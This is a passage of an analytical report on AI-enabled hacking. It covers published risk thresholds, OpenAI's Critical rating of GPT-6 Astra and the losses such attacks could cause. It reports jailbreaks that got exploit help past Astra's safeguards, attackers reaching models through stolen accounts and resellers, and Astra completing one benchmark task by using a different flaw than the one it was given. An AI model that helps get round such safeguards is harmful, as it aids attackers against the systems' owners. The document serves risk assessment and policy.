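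Google's May case complicates this reading because those criminals did prepare a zero-day, so old weaknesses evidently don't meet every attacker's needs. Still, the zero-day was a familiar kind of login flaw, and using a new flaw doesn't by itself make an attack a new kind.

The second reading explains attackers' behaviour better, because they would have good reason to use old weaknesses whatever AI could do. But that doesn't show that AI has given them new methods that they are holding back. We would expect mostly familiar attacks under either reading, so seeing them does little to settle which is right.

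These observations would be more informative:

| What happens | If AI only makes attacks cheaper or easier | If attackers haven't yet needed new methods |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations fix most of their old weaknesses | Successful attacks become rarer | Some attackers switch to methods that no human team could have developed |
| Attackers use strong AI against well-defended targets | They do no better than the best human teams could | Some succeed where those teams would have failed |
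| Police or researchers obtain attackers' files | They find methods that human experts already had or could develop | They find new methods that the attackers were saving |

Researchers could start on the first of these now. If US federal agencies that meet CISA's three-day deadline suffer fewer break-ins than slower organisations, and the remaining break-ins use familiar methods, that would support the first reading. Researchers would also have to count failed attempts, because attackers might move to easier targets. Evidence that attackers had switched to zero-days wouldn't be enough to support the second reading, since human teams find those too.

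Attackers' files may be easier to get than they used to be. The FBI reports that by early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Some analysts have examined panels that attackers were using. Records from such panels could show what the attackers asked for, which model they used and how often it failed. But attackers who leave their panels exposed are probably not the most skilled, so the records could miss the cases that matter most.

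The attackers seen in autumn 2026 mostly used models weaker than those in AISI's tests, and the NCSC expects downloadable models to reach a comparable level during 2027. If only the strongest models can produce new kinds of attack, most attackers haven't had the chance to try. Another year of familiar attacks would be better evidence that AI doesn't make new kinds possible if attackers had such models by then and could no longer easily enter well-defended targets by old means.

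## Turning the evidence into risk thresholds

Developers and governments have to decide what to do about a new model before anyone knows how attackers will use it. Many rely on risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or expected harm at which they have said they will require safeguards or restrict a model. The main published thresholds for hacking mostly cover attacks that AI would make cheaper or easier, and none clearly requires a model to do more than the best human hackers can.

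### What the published thresholds cover

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can either find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out whole attacks on hardened targets, using "novel strategies", when told only what to achieve. A hardened system is one its owner has set up to resist attack.

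In the framework's April 2025 version, a model counted as High if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Irregular describes High more strictly, as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

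Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model crossed the cyber threshold if it helped attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The previous version based the threshold on whether AI could cut the resources needed for such attacks at least tenfold.

Irregular also writes that Anthropic's policy has comparable thresholds, but the 2025 version had no formal threshold for hacking. It listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as something Anthropic would keep investigating.

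The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and mentions both lower barriers for attackers and attacks with greater impact. Each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. Companies often revise their policies, so the 2025 wording may have changed.

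| Threshold | What would count | Effects covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (2025) | Removing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks | Cost, and speed where time is the bottleneck |
| OpenAI Critical, first condition | Zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help | Cost and skill floor |
| OpenAI Critical, second condition | Novel attack strategies from only a high-level goal | Cost and skill floor, possibly ceiling |
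| Google DeepMind (2025) | Enough help to add severe expected harm | Any effect, if the harm is large enough |
| Anthropic (2025, under investigation) | Enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Cost and skill floor, possibly ceiling |
| EU code | Lower barriers for attackers | Cost and skill floor |
| EU code | Attacks with greater impact | Cost, possibly ceiling |

A "Critical" rating is not evidence that AI has expanded which attacks are possible, because a model can earn it by doing what people already do. Human researchers have long sold zero-day exploits for hardened phones and browsers. The first condition adds that the model must work without their help, which saves labour and expertise. The second comes closer to requiring a new kind of attack because it asks for "novel" strategies, but penetration testers also devise new strategies when they attack an unfamiliar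 network.

Thresholds that emphasise working without people could also trigger too late. Irregular criticises early risk frameworks for focusing mainly on whether a model could carry out a whole intrusion alone. A model can make attacks much cheaper by speeding up only the steps that need rare expertise, while a person still directs the attack. For example, XBOW's experts used a public OpenAI model to build a Chrome exploit chain in six days, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical.

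### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. Irregular describes the decision as a precaution, because OpenAI didn't wait for definitive evidence that the model could automate whole attacks.

OpenAI was cautious again in August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

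The perfect ExploitBench score was weak evidence for this. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. The version with newer flaws gave stronger evidence, because Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

The best evidence came from laboratory trials on real products. Astra received the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts watched for safety problems and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit chain for a widely used browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the chain, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of a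 hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The Critical conditions don't require a comparison with people, and OpenAI didn't report one. The browser trial took 41 hours in total. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models, a Chrome exploit chain would have taken a team of four six to nine months. OpenAI hasn't named the browser in the trial, so the targets may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI makes this work much faster.

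Whether Astra meets the first condition depends on how "many" and "hardened" are interpreted. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system in its own trials, and Irregular found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating looks right if an up-to-date mainstream browser counts as hardened, and doubtful if only the best-protected systems do. OpenAI had good reason to choose the stricter rating, since the harm from releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards would be hard to undo.

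AISI's Zero Energy test is more relevant to the second condition, because the models received only a goal. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. That judgment is valuable because AISI is independent of OpenAI, but the setup error and the lack of active defenders make it questionable whether the target counts as "hardened" here too. AISI's judgment applies to the models without their safeguards, not to the public versions.

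### What the rating required

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also encrypted saved copies of the model and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. One large training run for a future version didn't restart until 28 August.

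The rating delayed Astra's release but didn't prevent it. It affected the public mainly by restricting who could use the model's hacking skills. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. For authorised attack exercises, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

These restrictions should limit how much Astra helps unskilled attackers, but people can get around them. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and some of them produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has since added defences against them. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the searchers could see Astra's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. Four outside companies found no jailbreak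 serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. This suggests that a general jailbreak would be expensive to find. But attackers could also steal a defender's account, and Martin reports that some already get access to models through illegal resellers.

OpenAI judged the safeguards against three catastrophic scenarios:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of power grids or other critical infrastructure
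- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

For each of its scenarios, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker would need. It considers these factors mainly because they could lead to a catastrophe, and its scenarios don't include a large number of ordinary break-ins.

### Many small losses or one large one

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose 100 capable groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That makes 100 successful attacks and $100 million in losses a year.

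Suppose AI gives 20 times as many groups the same ability. Losses would rise to $2 billion a year, even though every attack would be of a familiar kind. If the number of groups stayed the same but AI made possible one new attack a decade that cost $50 billion, that would add an average of $5 billion a year.

With these numbers, the new attack is worse, since the extra groups add only $1.9 billion a year. But modest changes to the assumptions can reverse the ranking:

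| Change to the example | Added by familiar attacks each year | Added by the new attack each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9 billion | $5 billion |
| Every group makes 150 attempts instead of 50 | $5.9 billion | $5 billion |
| The extra groups succeed half as often | $0.95 billion | $5 billion |
| The new attack happens once in 50 years | $1.9 billion | $1 billion |

The frequency of the new attack is the hardest number to estimate. If such attacks happen at random and average one a decade, there is a 37% chance that none will happen in a given ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. The increase in familiar attacks would be much easier to notice, because successful attacks would rise from 100 to 2,000 a year.

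A threshold based only on the hardest attacks would miss that increase. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when a model can take over a well-defended network. A weaker model that can break into small businesses would not trigger them, even if it gave the 1,900 extra groups everything they needed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals. If so, most of the added harm in the near future could come from attacks that such a threshold would miss.

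A threshold based on average cost would have the opposite weakness. A government might spend $100 million on a new attack that does $50 billion of damage, and the price of ordinary break-ins would give no warning of it.

It would therefore make sense to have both thresholds. For the cost threshold, testers could measure a model's cost per successful attack on a lightly defended network, including failed attempts. The break-even rule suggests setting the threshold where that cost, plus the cost of finding victims and collecting the money, falls below what an ordinary victim is worth to a criminal. Cyber ranges already provide the cost per successful attack.

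The definition of serious harm matters too. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither the $2 billion in annual losses nor the $50 billion attack would qualify on financial losses alone, although Astra's financial scenario set a lower threshold. Google DeepMind's wording could cover many small losses if its researchers added them together and considered the total severe.

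### Including defenders' gains

So far the example leaves out what AI does for defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS, says that besides finding flaws, AI could make penetration testing affordable for organisations that could never pay for it before. It also points out that one fix by a software developer can protect thousands of customers.

To offset a 20-fold increase in groups, defenders would have to reduce the success rate from 2% to 0.1%. Four more of Lohn's leaky layers would be enough if they failed independently, since together they would let through only about 3% of the attacks that succeed now.

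But not all organisations will improve equally. Suppose 60% use AI to cut attackers' success rate to 0.2%, while the other 40% stay at 2%. If the 2,000 groups choose targets at random, the average success rate is 0.92% and losses fall from $2 billion to $920 million. If the groups can identify the weaker organisations and attack only those, losses stay at $2 billion. The organisations that improved are much safer, but the others suffer more attacks.

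Some of those neighbours run essential services. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half said they lacked staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about having to shut systems down. Giving these operators a better model for finding flaws wouldn't solve either problem. Money for staff and backup equipment might reduce losses more.

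Safeguards can also hurt defenders. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it expected legitimate users to face more friction than it ultimately intended. If a restriction prevents $500 million of attacks but delays fixes that would have prevented $600 million, it does more harm than good. Early access for trusted defenders reduces that harm, but small projects with widely used software may be the last to get it. According to IAPS, Glasswing's launch partners were mainly large technology companies, while Anthropic committed $4 million to open-source security organisations.

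### What each kind of evidence could trigger

The evidence in earlier sections justifies different responses, and some of it arrives too late to affect a model's release.

| Evidence | What it could trigger | How late it arrives | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker prices | A closer look at one type of product | Months or years, if brokers publish at all | Exploits may lose value because they stop working sooner, even if they cost as much to build |
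| Bug bounties | More money for checking reports and fixing flaws | Weeks or months | Payments may change because of false reports or a sponsor's budget |
| Time to exploit | Shorter patching deadlines | Months, with corrections for years | One old zero-day can make the average negative |
| Tests of finding flaws | Early access for defenders | Before release, if the developer tests then | Counts rise with spending and may include unchecked reports |
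| Tests of building exploits and breaking into networks | Safeguards before release and limits on internal use | Before release, or weeks to months after | Human results are usually missing, and some defences may be off |
| Skill trials | Stricter refusals, or a delay in releasing a model's weights | Months, by which time newer models are out | Small samples and refusals can hide a real effect |
| Reports of real attacks | Emergency patching orders and a review of existing thresholds | Weeks or months after the harm, or never | AI use may spread without any rise in total attacks |

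Broker prices are the weakest trigger. Even if prices halved, that wouldn't show which model was responsible, and the model might be out of date by the time anyone noticed the drop. Prices are more useful for deciding what to test next. For example, if exploits for office firewalls suddenly became cheap, AISI could add such firewalls to its next cyber range.

Patching data can justify action without showing that AI is the reason attackers are exploiting flaws quickly. CISA can require federal agencies to install urgent fixes within three days because of that speed, whatever its cause. Restricting a particular model needs stronger evidence, since the restriction will help only if that model makes a difference to attacks.

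The delays matter because models improve quickly. IAPS reports that, around the time of Mythos, the UK government assessed that AI's hacking capabilities were doubling every four months. At that rate, they would grow eightfold during a trial that took a year to design, run and publish. A finding of no uplift would therefore be a poor reason to remove safeguards from the newest model, though a finding of large uplift would be more useful because newer models would probably help at least as much.

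Tests are likely to be the only evidence available before a release, but they are a poor guide to how much harm will follow. A test result could instead trigger temporary safeguards, with later evidence used to decide whether to keep them. But a low number of attacks could mean either that the safeguards worked or that they were unnecessary. Evidence of attacks using a downloadable model of similar ability would help show which. If attackers had free use of such a model for a year and did little extra damage, that would be a better reason to relax the closed model's safeguards than a low number of attacks using the closed model.

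Better public data would help too. IAPS recommends that the US create a Bureau of Cyber Statistics and test models itself, because most published evaluations depend on what developers report. In the invented example, a reliable yearly count of all successful attacks, with or without AI, would show whether the total was closer to 100 or 2,000.

### The dispute over marginal risk

Even with perfect data, people would disagree about the baseline for marginal risk, which is the extra risk from releasing one more model. Some measure it against a world without AI, and others against the models attackers can already use.

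Suppose attackers would cause $100 million of damage a year without AI, but cause $1 billion with existing models and would cause $1.1 billion with a new one. Damage with the new model would be $1 billion higher than with no AI, but only $100 million higher than with existing models.

The argument for comparing a new model with existing ones is that its developer controls only the last $100 million. Holding the model back wouldn't remove the other $900 million, and it would deprive defenders of a better tool. This argument gets stronger as downloadable models catch up, because safeguards on a closed model protect much less once people can download an equally capable one. In the spring, IAPS expected adversaries to have a model as good as Mythos by November 2026 or sooner. A downloadable model that AISI found comparable to the later Mythos 5 came out that month.

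The objection is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows any model that raises expected losses by less than 25% over existing models, and every new model raises them by 20%. Every model passes, but after ten releases, yearly losses have grown from $100 million to about $620 million. At one release every two months, that takes less than two years.

Rival developers can also use each other as an excuse. If two companies are about to release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own model will add almost nothing to what attackers can do, because they will have the other one anyway. If both release their models, attackers gain a new capability and neither company accepts responsibility for it.

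The label "already available" can also hide important differences between models. A downloadable model that succeeds once in ten attempts isn't equivalent to a closed one that succeeds every time, even though both have carried out the same attack. A fair comparison would include the cost of each successful attack, how much skill the user needs, whether the safeguards work, and what defenders have fixed since the older model came out.

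OpenAI's 2025 framework used both baselines. Under it, OpenAI tracked harms that people couldn't have caused on the same scale, or at the same cost, with tools available in about 2021 and no frontier AI. That baseline doesn't move when a rival releases a model. But the framework let OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but repeated changes could still leave all developers with weaker safeguards than they started with.

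The existing-models baseline is better for deciding whether restricting one new model would help. The fixed no-AI baseline is better for deciding whether total losses have become unacceptable and governments need to act on all models or spend more on defence. In the example above, a cap of $500 million a year would trigger action at the ninth release, although no single release had broken the 25% rule. Banning the ninth model would still leave annual losses of about $430 million from the first eight. Nobody can recall the downloadable models, so a cap would have to trigger well before losses reached the level it was meant to prevent.
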